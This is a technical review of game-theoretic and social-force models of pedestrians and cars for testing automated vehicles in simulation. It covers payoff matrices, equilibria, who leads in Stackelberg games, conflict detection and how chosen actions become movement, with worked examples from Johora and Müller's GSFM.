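# Game-theoretic models of pedestrians and cars for testing automated vehicles in simulation

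## Why tests of automated cars need simulated people who react

Developers test automated vehicles (AVs), which are driven by software, on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulation, where the software steers a virtual car through a virtual street. The simulation also needs other people, and game-theoretic models are one way to decide how they behave. These models treat an encounter, such as one between a car and a pedestrian who both need the same few metres of road, as a small game. Each side picks one of a few actions, and a payoff matrix, a table of numbers, gives what each side gets from every combination of actions. The solution of the game predicts who goes first.

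*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a simulator, notes that testing on real roads is costly, possibly unsafe and hard to scale. Road testing is also slow because the most important encounters are rare. *Cyclists interactions with other road users from a safety perspective* (Kaths, 2022) describes traffic as a pyramid, with many normal encounters at the base, fewer conflicts above them and a few crashes at the tip. In a conflict, two road users will risk colliding if neither changes course or speed. A test car could drive for a very long time before a child steps out from behind a parked van, but a simulator can stage that encounter a thousand times, with the child stepping out slightly later each time.

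Time to arrival (TTA) and post-encroachment time (PET) measure how close an encounter came to a crash. TTA is the number of seconds until the vehicle reaches the crossing point at its present speed, so a car 30 metres away travelling at 10 metres per second has a TTA of 3 seconds. PET is the number of seconds between one road user leaving the conflict point and the other reaching it. If the pedestrian clears the car's path after 2.2 seconds and the car gets there after 3, the PET is 0.8 seconds. A pedestrian can estimate the TTA before stepping out, but an observer can work out the PET only after the encounter.

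A UN body adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Manufacturers will have to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria, UN News (2026) reported. The proposal for a global technical regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, would also require a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle can drive safely.

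### What goes wrong with a recording

The simplest way to add people and cars to a simulated street is to replay a log, a recording of where everyone was at each moment of a real drive. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *ReactSim-Bench* that a replay is fully realistic while the AV does exactly what the recorded car did, but that AVs often do something else. If the AV slows where the recorded car did not, the car behind it still moves as it did in the log and hits the AV.

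Li and colleagues measured how often this happens. They ran four driving models through the same reconstructed scenes twice, once among replayed vehicles and once among vehicles that brake when something blocks their way. Across 656 pairs of runs, 195 replay runs ended in a collision that was not the AV's fault, compared with 9 runs with reactive traffic. Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed hard braking by the AV, so the recording itself produced most of them. Li and colleagues also write in the abstract that replay under-counts the crashes an AV does cause. They counted 113 such crashes under replay and 139 with reactive traffic, but the confidence interval of the difference includes zero. They have not tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving.

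Zhang and colleagues collected 2,636 scenarios in which the AV departs from the log, and replay produced at least one collision with the AV in 83.46% of them. They chose those scenarios because the surrounding cars would have to react, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary driving. But it shows that in close traffic, a recording stops being usable almost as soon as the AV departs from it.

Simulated pedestrians more often follow a script than react to the car. They start along a fixed path when the car comes within a set distance or at a set time. In Li and colleagues' tests, the scripted pedestrian started walking even when the car was on a parallel road, and it never crossed earlier when the automated vehicle (AV) gave way. Their reactive pedestrian crossed earlier in 92% of such cases. The script also produced no collisions, so ranking pedestrian models by collisions alone would have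 put it first. A scripted pedestrian can test whether an AV brakes for a moving obstacle, but not what happens when the AV creeps forward, hesitates or stops to give way, because the pedestrian does the same thing each time.

Some researchers keep replay on purpose. *DriveMLP* (2026) uses it for training because its reward compares the learner's path with that of the recorded human driver, and the comparison would be meaningless if the surrounding traffic had changed. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) got its most robust results by training on half reactive and half replayed traffic. *DriveE2E* (2025) uses replay for testing because it is realistic and repeatable, while reactive models may be unstable or unrealistic. A simulated pedestrian who reacts in the wrong way can mislead a tester as badly as one who does not react, so much of the work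 on these models goes into fitting and checking them.

The alternative to replay is a closed-loop test, a simulation in which the AV and the other road users respond to each other. At each step, the AV's software uses the map and everyone's movements so far to produce the AV's next position, and the simulator works out everyone else's next position from the same history. The simulator then adds the new positions to the history, and the cycle repeats. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark is only partly closed-loop, because the surrounding cars respond to the AV but the AV follows a path fixed in advance.

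### What the simulated pedestrian has to do

In a closed-loop simulation, the simulated pedestrian must detect a coming conflict, choose a response, carry it out with plausible movement, and then react to what the car does. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a car that brakes late may hesitate, run or go back. Li and colleagues built all three responses into their simulated pedestrian.

*Modeling Interactions of Multimodal Road Users in Shared Spaces* (Johora and Müller, 2021; first presented in 2018) separates simple interactions from complex ones. In a simple interaction, such as when someone jumps in front of a car, the driver brakes or swerves without weighing options, so a rule that maps what the driver sees to an action is enough. Complex interactions need a game-theoretic model because each person acts on a guess about what the other will do. For example, when a car approaches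 at moderate speed, the pedestrian may expect the driver to slow down if she keeps walking, while the driver makes a similar guess about her.

A simulated pedestrian must also not have too much information. In Li and colleagues' model, the pedestrian perceives only the current state of the vehicles, delayed by a reaction time, and not their future states. Zhang and colleagues explain why this restriction matters. A simulator that controls both the AV and everyone else can coordinate them to avoid collisions, but in a real test it does not control the AV.

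A pedestrian's decision depends on what she expects of the driver, whose decision depends on what he expects of her, and so on without a natural end. Camara, Bellotto and colleagues (2020) explain in *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II*, a review of the field, that game theory computes the limit of this regress directly, without working through each level. A logit model, which turns a weighted sum of features into the probability of each choice, leaves the regress out. Johora and Müller (2022) write in *On Intercultural Transferability and Calibration of Heterogeneous Shared Space Motion Models* that each person in such a model decides from present data without considering what others might do.

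### A game of Chicken at the kerb

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. In the street version, a pedestrian and a car each choose whether to continue or decelerate. The payoffs below are the starting values from Johora and Müller's 2018 model, without the pedestrian's third option in that model, passing behind the car. The pedestrian's payoff comes first in each cell.

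| | Car continues | Car decelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian continues** | −100, −100 | 2, 0 |
| **Pedestrian decelerates** | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. If the car continues, the pedestrian should decelerate, because she gets 0 instead of −100. If the car decelerates, she should continue, because she gets 2 instead of 0. The car has the same payoffs, so neither player has a dominant strategy, which is an action that is best whatever the other does. Lin and Tian (2025) note in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* that dominant strategies are rare in realistic traffic.

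The game instead has Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Two cells qualify. In one, the pedestrian continues and the car decelerates, and in the other they do the reverse. When both decelerate, either would gain 2 by continuing, so that cell is not an equilibrium. The crash is not one either, because either would do better by decelerating.

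The game has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies, where each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. If the car continues with probability *q*, the pedestrian expects −100*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − 102*q* from continuing and 0 from decelerating. She is willing to randomise only if the two are equal, which gives *q* = 2/102, or about 2%. By symmetry, she continues with the same probability. Both therefore slow down in about 96% of encounters, and they collide in about one in 2,600.

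Johora and Müller meant their numbers as a ranking of outcomes. A ranking is enough to find the two pure equilibria, but the mixed one depends on the sizes of the numbers. Suppose the pedestrian's payoff for a crash is −1,000 instead of −100, which better reflects who gets hurt. The pure equilibria don't change, but in the mixed one the car's probability of continuing drops to 2/1,002, about 0.2%, while the pedestrian's remains at 2%. Oddly, the pedestrian has more to lose but behaves as before, while the car becomes more careful, because each side's probability has to keep the other side indifferent between its options.

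*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies the game of Chicken to crosswalks. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary for planners published by Planetizen, Millard-Ball observes that on most streets pedestrians yield to cars even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose. That outcome is one of the game's two pure equilibria, but the payoff table does not determine which of the two will occur. Camara and colleagues report that theorists still disagree about what a player should do when a game has several equilibria. A simulator still needs a rule for moving the pedestrian, so modellers add structure to the game. Examples are a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to an action first, and Sequential Chicken, in which both sides choose again at every step of their approach.

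Millard-Ball was mainly interested in what changes when the car is an AV. If pedestrians know that it will always stop for them, their best response is always to keep walking, and he expects them to cross with impunity wherever the car has room to brake. Recordings of pedestrians among human drivers would not contain this behaviour. A model built on payoffs can produce it, but observation is needed to find out whether people will really act that way.

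### Where these models come from

Researchers modelled traffic encounters as games before the AV industry took an interest in the idea. Kita (1999), in *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section*, objected that most studies of merging looked only at how through traffic affects the merging car, although drivers on the main road often change lanes to let it in. In *Game theoretical analysis of interaction between merging and through cars at on-ramps*, he modelled the pair as a game with mixed strategies, in which each driver predicts the other's action, and applied the model to videotaped traffic. Bjørnskau later studied cyclists at Norwegian zebra crossings, where cyclists who ride across must yield to drivers, but drivers must yield to anyone on foot. The cyclist can wait, ride, or get off and walk. Neither outcome the rules prescribe is a stable solution of the game.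 If a driver refuses to yield, the cyclist may get off and walk, and the driver then has to wait longer, so the game predicts that drivers yield to cyclists who ride. At the three crossings where Bjørnskau checked, drivers mostly did so, even though the rules required the cyclists to yield.

Game-theoretic models entered street simulators through town planning. A shared space is a street without lanes, signals or fixed priority, where cars and pedestrians negotiate who goes first. For *Social and Spatial Behaviour in Shared Spaces* (2012), Schönauer, Stubenschrott and colleagues filmed a square in Graz, Austria, before and after it was converted from a roundabout, and argued that planners needed a simulator to try out such designs before building them. The simulator's first description, *Modeling Concepts for Mixed Traffic* (2012), already included a game-theoretic model for social interactions.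 In the journal version, *Modeling Concepts for Mixed Traffic* (2013), a separate system detects when two road users would collide if they kept to their paths, and a game resolves the conflict. *Comparing Calibrated Shared Space Simulation Model with Real-Life Data* (2014) compared the simulation with trajectories from two real sites. Like the earlier simulator, Johora and Müller's Game-Theoretic Social Force Model (GSFM), from 2018, uses a game to decide what road users do and a model of pushes and pulls to move them. It extends this approach to conflicts among more than two road users.

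### The order of work

Someone who builds such a pedestrian today first has to define the game, by deciding who moves first and which actions each side can take, and then turn the pedestrian's decision into movement in the simulator. The next step is to set payoffs that depend on features such as speed and distance, fit them to recorded traffic, and check the model on cases the fit did not use. The limits of a one-shot game start to show at this point, because people reconsider as they approach each other and do not always play the equilibrium. The builder has to decide how much of this to add and whether another kind of pedestrian model would work better. It is worth running the pedestrian against the vehicle under test, and asking how far a safety case can rely on the results, only after these decisions are made.

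## Choosing who moves first and which actions are open

Before setting payoffs, a modeler has to decide whether the car and the pedestrian choose at the same time or in turn, who chooses first if they take turns, and which actions each can take. These decisions can affect the outcome more than the payoffs do. The same payoff matrix can make the car drive on in every encounter if it chooses first, and give way in every encounter if the pedestrian chooses first.

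### Choosing at once or in turn

In a simultaneous game, each side picks an action without seeing the other's choice. In a Stackelberg game, the leader acts first, and the follower sees that action before responding. Backward induction solves a Stackelberg game by finding the follower's best response to each action the leader could take, then picking the leader's best action given those responses. Unless there are ties, this gives exactly one answer, which is convenient for a simulator that has to choose the pedestrian's action, but it isn't evidence that people take turns.

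Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, looked for such evidence in six sets of recorded trajectories. They extracted nearly 12,000 encounters between vehicles and noted when each vehicle's speed departed from what the road alone would explain. They called an encounter concurrent if these changes came within 0.4 seconds of each other, and sequential if one vehicle clearly changed first. Depending on the dataset and the kind of encounter, 34% to 59% were concurrent and 34% to 55% were sequential. The order was stable in at least 80% of the sequential encounters, though "stable" allowed one reversal.

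These figures do not favour either kind of game. The vehicle that changed second often wasn't reacting to the first, since only about 41% of the pairs the researchers could assess showed a measurable response. About 64% of those responses came within 0.4 seconds, so some of the "concurrent" encounters may be quick leader-follower ones. The study also covered only encounters between vehicles. Pedestrians can stop within a step, so their timing may be quite different.

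A model's purpose can also determine whether its players move simultaneously or in turn. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, used a simultaneous game for a cyclist and a car at a zebra crossing because they treated the encounter as both sides' last chance to act. They also wanted a collision rate, which a pure equilibrium cannot give because each side always does the same thing. In their mixed equilibrium, the cyclist rides out in front of a human driver about 6% of the time and the driver keeps going about 3% of the time, so both go in roughly 17 of 10,000 encounters. They chose the payoffs by judgement, so the rate is only an illustration. A Stackelberg game with sensible payoffs and an attentive follower would produce no collisions, because the follower sees the leader's action and keeps clear. A builder who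 chooses that form has to add human error some other way.

### What each side can do

In GSFM, the car can continue or decelerate. The pedestrian has both of these options and can also deviate, which means passing behind the car. Johora and Müller let only pedestrians deviate because a car's movement is non-holonomic, meaning it cannot step sideways as a pedestrian can and changes direction only while rolling along a curve.

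Drivers do sometimes swerve where they have room. Johora, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Generalizability of Motion Models for Road Users*, found this in recordings from a university campus in Dalian, China, which has more free space than the Hamburg street on which they had mainly built GSFM. They left the game unchanged and added swerving to the social force model, which moves road users by adding a pull towards their goal to the repulsion from obstacles and other people. The simulated car can therefore swerve around a pedestrian, but the pedestrian's decision in the game doesn't account for this.

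Other models use different sets of actions. The simulator that Schönauer and colleagues presented in 2012 let players continue, brake, or avoid the other by going left or right. Ezzati Amini (2022), in *An Interaction Game for Prediction of Road Users' Conflict Resolution Strategies*, also treats left and right deviation as separate actions. The direction matters because a pedestrian who turns towards the side the car is coming from will pass behind it, while one who turns the other way stays in front of it for longer. But every extra action needs payoffs, and recordings may contain few examples for fitting them. In the Hamburg scenes that Johora and Müller used in 2022, pedestrians deviated in only 23 of 198 decisions.

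In that 2022 paper, "continue" in the payoff matrices and "accelerate" in the statistical tables are the same pedestrian action. The name "accelerate" may come from the 2018 version of GSFM, in which a pedestrian who continues does so at maximum speed.

### Solving the 2018 matrix

The full bare matrix in Johora and Müller's 2018 paper extends the two-action game above with the option to deviate. Its ranking assumes that everyone wants to arrive safely and quickly. The car's payoff now comes first in each cell.

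| | Pedestrian continues | Pedestrian decelerates | Pedestrian deviates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Car continues** | −100, −100 | 2, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Car decelerates** | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The paper's caption swaps the two players. It labels the rows as the pedestrian's three actions and the columns as the driver's two, but the printed matrix has two rows and three columns. Anyone who builds a simulation from the caption will give the car's payoffs to the pedestrian.

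Suppose first that both sides choose at the same time. If the car continues, the pedestrian does best by deviating, for a payoff of 1. If the car decelerates, she does best by continuing, for a payoff of 2. The car does best by decelerating if she continues, and by continuing if she does anything else. The game therefore has two pure equilibria. In one, the car continues and the pedestrian deviates to pass behind it. In the other, the pedestrian continues and the car decelerates.

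There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the pedestrian never decelerates because deviating is better for her whenever the car might continue. If the car continues with probability *q*, she expects 2 − 102*q* from continuing, as in the two-action game, and *q* from deviating. The two are equal when *q* = 2/103. The car's payoffs have not changed, so she again continues with probability 2/102, or 1/51. Both continue with probability 2/103 × 1/51, about 4 times in 10,000. In about 96% of encounters, the car brakes while the pedestrian walks round behind it, which benefits neither of them and is unrealistic.

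When the car moves first, it gets 2 if it continues, because the pedestrian will then deviate, and 0 if it decelerates, because she will then continue. So it continues every time, and every pedestrian passes behind it.

In the bare matrix, the car as leader always continues, and a pedestrian facing a car that continues never waits. But in the scenes from the Hamburg street that Johora and Müller used in 2022, real drivers decelerated in 90 of 115 decisions, and pedestrians waited about as often as they deviated (20 times and 23 times). With the car as leader, the model can make it yield only through features of the situation, such as speed and distance, that raise or lower the payoffs.

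The 2018 paper has an example in which they do. A car meets two pedestrians, and after the adjustments it gets 0 from continuing if they keep out of its way and 2 from decelerating, so it decelerates. But in this matrix decelerating is the car's best action whatever the pedestrians do, so it would also yield in a simultaneous game.

This is true of the 2018 model in general. Let *c* be what the features add to the car's payoff for continuing, and *d* what they add for decelerating. As long as the pedestrian would keep clear of a car that continues, the leading car compares 2 + *c* with *d*. It yields when *d* exceeds *c* by more than 2, and decelerating is then a dominant strategy. The car anticipates the pedestrian's response, but because she would keep clear, its decision depends only on whether a sum of features passes a threshold. The game matters more for the pedestrian's decision, because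 her best action depends on what the car does.

### Who should lead

The same matrix gives the opposite result if the pedestrian leads. If she continues, the car decelerates and she gets 2. If she decelerates or deviates, the car continues and she gets 0 or 1. So she always continues, and the car gives way. Each side does better by leading than by following.

Schönauer and colleagues, whose simulator also used Stackelberg games, asked "Who is the leader?" on a 2012 slide. GSFM makes the faster road user the leader, which means the car. Johora and colleagues tried the car, the pedestrian and a leader chosen at random, and the car worked best. With the payoff matrix alone, a leading pedestrian would match the Hamburg drivers' behaviour far better, but the added features can make a leading car yield as often as cars do in the recordings. A fair comparison therefore has to fit the payoffs separately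 for each choice of leader. Payoffs that fit well with the car leading may fit badly with the pedestrian leading, and this would not show that pedestrians follow.

In the 2018 version of GSFM, a central program called the host agent detects the conflict, appoints the leader and organises the game, so the two sides can never disagree about who is leading, as they can on a real street. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) describes a game between a robot and a human in which both may think they are leading, or both may think they are following. A follower in this model picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad, and a leader assumes that the other player will do so.

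With Johora and Müller's payoffs, a car and a pedestrian who both acted as leader would collide, because each would continue and expect the other to keep clear. If both acted as follower, the car would stop, and the pedestrian would wait or walk round behind it. An AV tester would want to see both situations, but a simulator that picks one leader for everybody cannot produce them. The AV under test also receives no signal that the simulator has made it the leader, and it may not act like one.

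Builders will also run into ties, though these are a smaller problem. The vehicle controller in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) can set the AV as either leader or follower. If the follower has several equally good responses, the controller picks the one that is best for the leader. This rule doesn't break the tie if those responses are also equally good for the leader. Suppose a long detour makes the pedestrian's payoff for deviating 0 instead of 1. If the car continues, waiting and deviating are now equally good for her, and the car gets 2 either way. The simulator then needs another rule to decide whether she waits or deviates.

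### A pedestrian who moves first

Michieli and Badia also built a game in which the pedestrian moves first. She stands on the pavement where there is no zebra crossing and decides whether to cross or stay off the road. The car then keeps going or brakes. This is an entry game, which economists use to model a firm deciding whether to enter a rival's market. The cyclist in Bjørnskau's *Zebra crossing game* has the same advantage of moving first.

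The payoffs are differences between times. The pedestrian needs about 2.67 seconds to cross a lane 3.75 metres wide at 1.4 metres per second. If she crosses, her payoff is the car's time to arrival minus her crossing time, which is positive when she clears the lane before the car arrives. If she stays out, her payoff is her crossing time minus the time a braking car would take to arrive, and the car's payoff is 0. If she crosses, the car brakes only when its time to arrival is shorter than her crossing time.

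Backward induction then gives three cases:

- If the TTA is longer than 2.67 seconds, she crosses and the car keeps going.
- If the TTA is shorter, but a braking car would take longer than 2.67 seconds to arrive, she crosses and the car brakes.
- If even a braking car would arrive sooner than that, she stays out.

Michieli and Badia ran a million simulated encounters with AVs and repeated the simulation with human drivers. The car started braking between 10 and 50 metres away, at a constant 2.5 metres per second squared. The pedestrians crossed more often in front of AVs, and more often without the car having to brake. But the AVs drove at about 30 kilometres per hour on average and reacted at once, while the human drivers averaged about 50 and needed 1.5 seconds to react. Putting the average speeds into Michieli and Badia's formulas separates the effect of speed from the effect of reaction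 time.

| Car | Pedestrian stays out if the car is nearer than | Car has to brake if it is nearer than |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h, reacts at once (the AV) | 13 m | 22 m |
| 30 km/h, reacts after 1.5 s | 21 m | 22 m |
| 50 km/h, reacts at once | 28 m | 37 m |
| 50 km/h, reacts after 1.5 s (the human driver) | 35 m | 37 m |

The pedestrian dares to cross in front of the AV at a distance of 13 metres. Slower reactions alone would raise that distance to 21 metres, and higher speed alone would raise it to 28. Michieli and Badia mention both causes, but speed accounts for more of the difference. A human driving at 30 would also see many of the extra crossings that the AV does, so the simulation's results reflect the difference in speed more than the difference between automated and human driving.

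This pedestrian also crosses whenever she would finish before the car arrives, even if the post-encroachment time (PET) would be a hundredth of a second. A builder would have to add a safety margin and estimate its size from recordings. The entry game does show how a sequential game can produce collisions. In a further run, Michieli and Badia let the human driver's reaction time vary from 0.8 seconds upwards while the pedestrian assumed about one second. She underestimated it about 3% of the time, and 0.036% of encounters ended in a crash. These crashes happened because the pedestrian was wrong about the driver, which is easier to defend to a safety assessor than crashes caused by both players choosing at random.

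### More than two road users

A car in a shared space often meets several people at once, and a full game would need payoffs for every combination of their actions. There are 6 combinations for one car and one pedestrian, 54 with three pedestrians, and 486 with five. Johora and Müller avoid this growth by having all the followers take the same action, so the payoff matrix still has 6 cells. The leading car considers only the nearest follower and the number of followers.

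When a game includes several cars, the rule that the faster road user leads no longer identifies a single leader. In the 2022 version of GSFM, if two cars on the road have the same pedestrian as their nearest conflict, the simulator merges their conflicts into one game, and whoever detects the conflict first leads. Ahmed, Johora and Müller (2022), in *Investigating the Role of Pedestrian Groups in Shared Spaces through Simulation Modeling*, instead pick one of the cars at random to lead. They do the same when two cars meet. Both cars have the same basic payoffs, so unless the features favour one of them, the randomly chosen leader drives on and the other brakes.

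Ahmed and colleagues also loosen the rule that all followers act alike. People walking together may follow whichever of them decides first, or they may split into subgroups that deal with the car separately and meet again on the other side. In one of their examples, a car slows down for five people, and some cross while the rest wait for it to pass.

Johora and Müller's 2018 model leaves out conflicts between followers, and between a follower and anyone outside the game, because the host agent might otherwise have to consider every possible subset of the people nearby. Two strangers who are followers in the same game cross together or wait together. In simulation, an AV that stops for the first will not meet the second setting off late, just as the AV starts to move again.

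## Turning a decision into movement in the simulator

Solving the game gives each road user a single action, such as "deviate". A simulator must have a position for every road user at every time step, so other parts of the program have to plan routes, detect the conflicts that call for a game, and carry out the chosen actions. These parts matter as much as the payoffs when testing an AV, because the AV responds to how the pedestrian moves and has no access to her decision.

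GSFM has one module for planning routes, one for moving road users by forces and one for handling conflicts as games. A controller selects which module controls each road user at any moment. Johora and Müller adapted this layout from the model in *Modelling shared space users via rule-based social force model* (Anvari, Bell and colleagues, 2015), which handled conflicts with rules instead of games.

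### Planning the route

The route planner accounts only for fixed obstacles, such as walls, benches and trees. It builds a visibility graph, whose points are the corners of the obstacles and the road user's start and goal. A line joins every two points that have no obstacle between them. A\*, a standard search algorithm, then finds the shortest route along these lines. That route would touch the corners, so Johora and Müller shift its turning points away from the obstacles. On an open street, the route is a straight line.

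The planner also needs a goal and a walking speed. When Johora and colleagues compared the simulation with recordings, they placed the goal beyond the pedestrian's last recorded position and set the speed to the pedestrian's recorded average, counting only moments above 0.8 metres per second. Anyone designing new encounters for an AV has to choose these values, which partly determine whether a conflict arises.

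### The forces

The social force model comes from Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics* (1995). They proposed that people walk as if forces acted on them, although the forces stand for motives and not for physical pushes. A pedestrian's acceleration in GSFM is the sum of three kinds of term:

- **The pull towards the goal** is (*v*₀ − *v*)/τ, where *v*₀ is the velocity she wants, *v* is her present velocity and τ is the relaxation time, which sets how quickly she closes the gap.
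- **The push from each other road user** is *V* · exp(−*d*/σ) · *F*, where *d* is the distance, *V* the strength and σ the range. The factor *F* weakens the push from people she cannot see.
- **The push from each obstacle** has the same form, with its own strength and range but without *F*.

Helbing and Molnár used an average desired speed of 1.34 metres per second and a relaxation time of 0.5 seconds. With these values, a pedestrian who starts from rest initially accelerates at about 2.7 metres per second squared and reaches 63% of her desired speed after half a second.

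The factor *F* is λ + (1 − λ)(1 + cos φ)/2, where φ is the angle between the pedestrian's direction of movement and the direction of the other person. In Johora and Müller's 2022 version, λ is 0.2, so someone straight ahead of her has the full effect, someone directly beside her has 60% of it, and someone directly behind her has 20%.

For a pedestrian near a car, their fit gave a strength of 10 and a range of 0.2 metres. The force then accelerates the pedestrian away from the car at about 0.8 metres per second squared at a distance of half a metre, and at less than 0.1 at one metre. A car at 30 kilometres per hour covers that metre in 0.12 seconds, so a force with such a short range cannot keep anyone out of its way, and the decision has to come earlier, from the game.

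The published values need care. Johora and Müller give *V* in metres squared per second squared, the unit of a potential. In Helbing and Molnár's model the force is the slope of that potential, which requires dividing *V* by σ, but GSFM's formula omits the division. With a range of 0.2 metres, the two readings differ by a factor of five. Johora and colleagues later fitted the force to the same Hamburg street and got a range of 0.91 metres, more than four times as long, so the recordings probably don't constrain the range much.

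Helbing and Molnár also allowed for attractions, such as friends and shop windows, and for random fluctuations. The 2022 equations of GSFM contain neither. A tester who wants the pedestrian to walk differently from run to run has to vary the pedestrian's starting position, speed or parameters.

### Recognising a conflict

Conflict recognition runs at regular intervals, from the car's point of view. In an intersection, the program checks every road user with whom the car does not already have an active conflict. It reports a new one if all of these conditions hold:

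- The other road user is within 18.4 metres.
- A pedestrian is within 113 degrees of the car's heading on either side, or another car within 90 degrees.
- The projected positions of the two are no more than 8 metres apart. The program projects each of them straight ahead by nine times their maximum speed.

On an ordinary stretch of road, the program checks only pedestrians and replaces the projection with a test of whether paths cross. It draws one line from a point one pedestrian's diameter behind the car to the car's goal, and another from the pedestrian to her goal. If the lines intersect, the program treats this as a conflict, even if she would reach the point where they cross long after the car had gone.

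The projection can also miss real conflicts. Johora and Müller don't give a unit for the factor of nine, but if speeds are in metres per second, the program projects positions nine seconds ahead. Suppose a car travelling at 5 metres per second is 15 metres from the crossing point, and a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second is 4 metres from it. Both will reach it in about three seconds. But after nine seconds, the car would be 30 metres past the point and the pedestrian nearly 9, so the projected positions are about 31 metres apart and the program finds no conflict. It would be safer to calculate the smallest distance between the two over the next several seconds.

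The view range also limits what an AV test can show. At 30 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 18 metres in 2.2 seconds. An AV that starts to give way from 40 metres may have nearly stopped before the game begins, and the simulated pedestrian will have ignored the early braking. The builder has to run the check for the AV, because the AV's own software does not include it.

### Encounters that skip the game

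Helbing and Molnár had already suggested using forces for routine situations and decision models for complex ones, and GSFM follows this division. When two pedestrians meet, repulsive forces move them aside. A car follows the car ahead and slows down if the gap falls below a minimum (8 metres in the 2022 version). In the 2018 version, a car follows another only if the leading car is within 10 degrees of the follower's heading and moving in nearly the same direction.

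Emergency stopping also bypasses the game. If a pedestrian has already started walking in front of the car, the car slows down to let her pass, whatever the payoffs. The 2018 version also applied this rule to pedestrians very close to the car, and limited it to those within 15 degrees of the car's heading. It had a similar rule for courtesy, in which a driver halved the car's speed for someone crossing ahead. The 2022 equations account for courtesy through the payoffs instead of a separate term.

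For cars, emergency stopping takes priority over the game's decision, which takes priority over following. Johora and Müller turned off emergency stopping when they adapted the model to the campus in Dalian, where pedestrians more often stopped or walked round the cars. The rule therefore describes how drivers behave on a particular street and may not hold elsewhere.

For pedestrians, the game's decision replaces the forces. As the equations stand, walls and other people exert no force on a pedestrian who is carrying out a decision. GSFM plays one game per conflict and the equations include no emergency reaction, so a pedestrian who has decided to continue will not jump back if the AV fails to brake.

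### Carrying out the three actions

A car that continues follows its planned movement. A pedestrian who continues does the same, unless her line to the goal would pass through or close to the car. In that case, she heads for a point 7 metres in front of the car. The formula uses the car's current position, so the point moves with the car. This causes no problem while the car is stopping for her. But if an AV keeps driving and the program updates the point at every step, the point keeps moving down the road and she turns to follow it.

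A pedestrian who decelerates halves her speed at every time step. If the simulator uses the half-second steps of the Hamburg recordings, she slows from 1.4 metres per second to 0.7, then 0.35, and covers about 0.7 metres before practically stopping. Johora and colleagues added a rule that she stops immediately when she is within a metre of the car.

A car's braking depends on its distance from the pedestrian. Beyond the critical distance of 8 metres, the program subtracts *v*²/(*d* − 8) from the car's speed, where *v* is the speed and *d* the distance. Within 8 metres, it halves the speed at each step.

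A car travelling at 8 metres per second, 18 metres from the pedestrian, has 10 metres in which to stop before it reaches the critical distance of 8 metres. Steady braking at 3.2 metres per second squared would be enough, but the formula gives 6.4, twice as much. The braking eases as the car slows, so the car loses more than half its speed in the first second and then creeps towards the 8-metre mark. If a programmer enters speeds in metres per second and subtracts the formula's full result at every half-second step, the car will lose 6.4 metres per second in the first step, which is harder than a real car can brake.

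The formula produces unrealistic braking just outside the critical distance. If the pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, the formula subtracts more speed than the car has, so the program has to set the speed to zero and the car stops instantly. At 7 metres, the same car would only halve its speed. A builder should cap the deceleration at what a real car can achieve. In an AV test, these equations move only the surrounding cars, but the AV has to react to those cars.

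A pedestrian who deviates heads for a point behind the car, then turns back towards her goal once the car has left her field of view. In the 2018 version, the point was as far behind the car as the car would travel in half a second, or in one second if it was stopping. That distance would shrink to zero as the car came to rest, putting the point inside the car. The 2022 version uses a fixed 7 metres instead, but this makes pedestrians move oddly while the car is still approaching. If the car is 15 metres up the road and the pedestrian is 4 metres from its path, the point is 22 metres up the road, so she turns about 80 degrees and walks almost straight along the road towards the oncoming car. Real pedestrians are more likely to slow down or angle slightly.

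Newer simulators model this stage in more detail. The framework in *The Development of Modeling Shared Spaces to Support Sustainable Transport Systems* draws smooth curves to a few possible target positions and rejects any that the road user could not complete before impact.

### With and without the game

To see what the game layer contributes, Johora and Müller simulated one of their 2018 scenes with and without it. In the recording of the scene, two cars slowed down to let pedestrians cross. With the layer, the same two cars slowed down, but the cars behind the first one stayed behind it instead of overtaking it as they had in the recording. Without the layer, all the cars swerved instead of stopping, and the pedestrians sometimes stopped and sometimes went back and forth.

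The back-and-forth is a known weakness of force models. Chraibi (2014), in *Oscillating behavior within the social force model*, traces it to forces that depend only on distance. In front of a stationary obstacle, the pull and the push balance at one point. A pedestrian who overshoots it meets a stronger push that sends her back, and she may then overshoot the other way. *Social Force in Pedestrian Crowd* (2021) takes from Kretz the condition that she settles without swinging only if 4τ*v*₀ is smaller than the range of the push. With Helbing and Molnár's speed and relaxation time, the range would have to exceed 2.7 metres, far more than either range fitted to the Hamburg street.

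Researchers disagree about whether better parameters can solve the problem. *Generalized Centrifugal Force Model for Pedestrian Dynamics* (2010) reports that weakening the push reduces the oscillations but lets simulated people overlap, and *Single-file pedestrian dynamics* (2023) concludes that any fix makes the model less simple. *On Oscillations in the Social Force Model* (Kretz, 2015) shows that suitable parameters prevent oscillations. The mathematics is right, but a push with a range of 2.7 metres would make people avoid strangers across the width of a pavement. A game avoids this dilemma in interactions with cars, because a pedestrian who has decided to wait slows down instead of hovering between a pull and a push.

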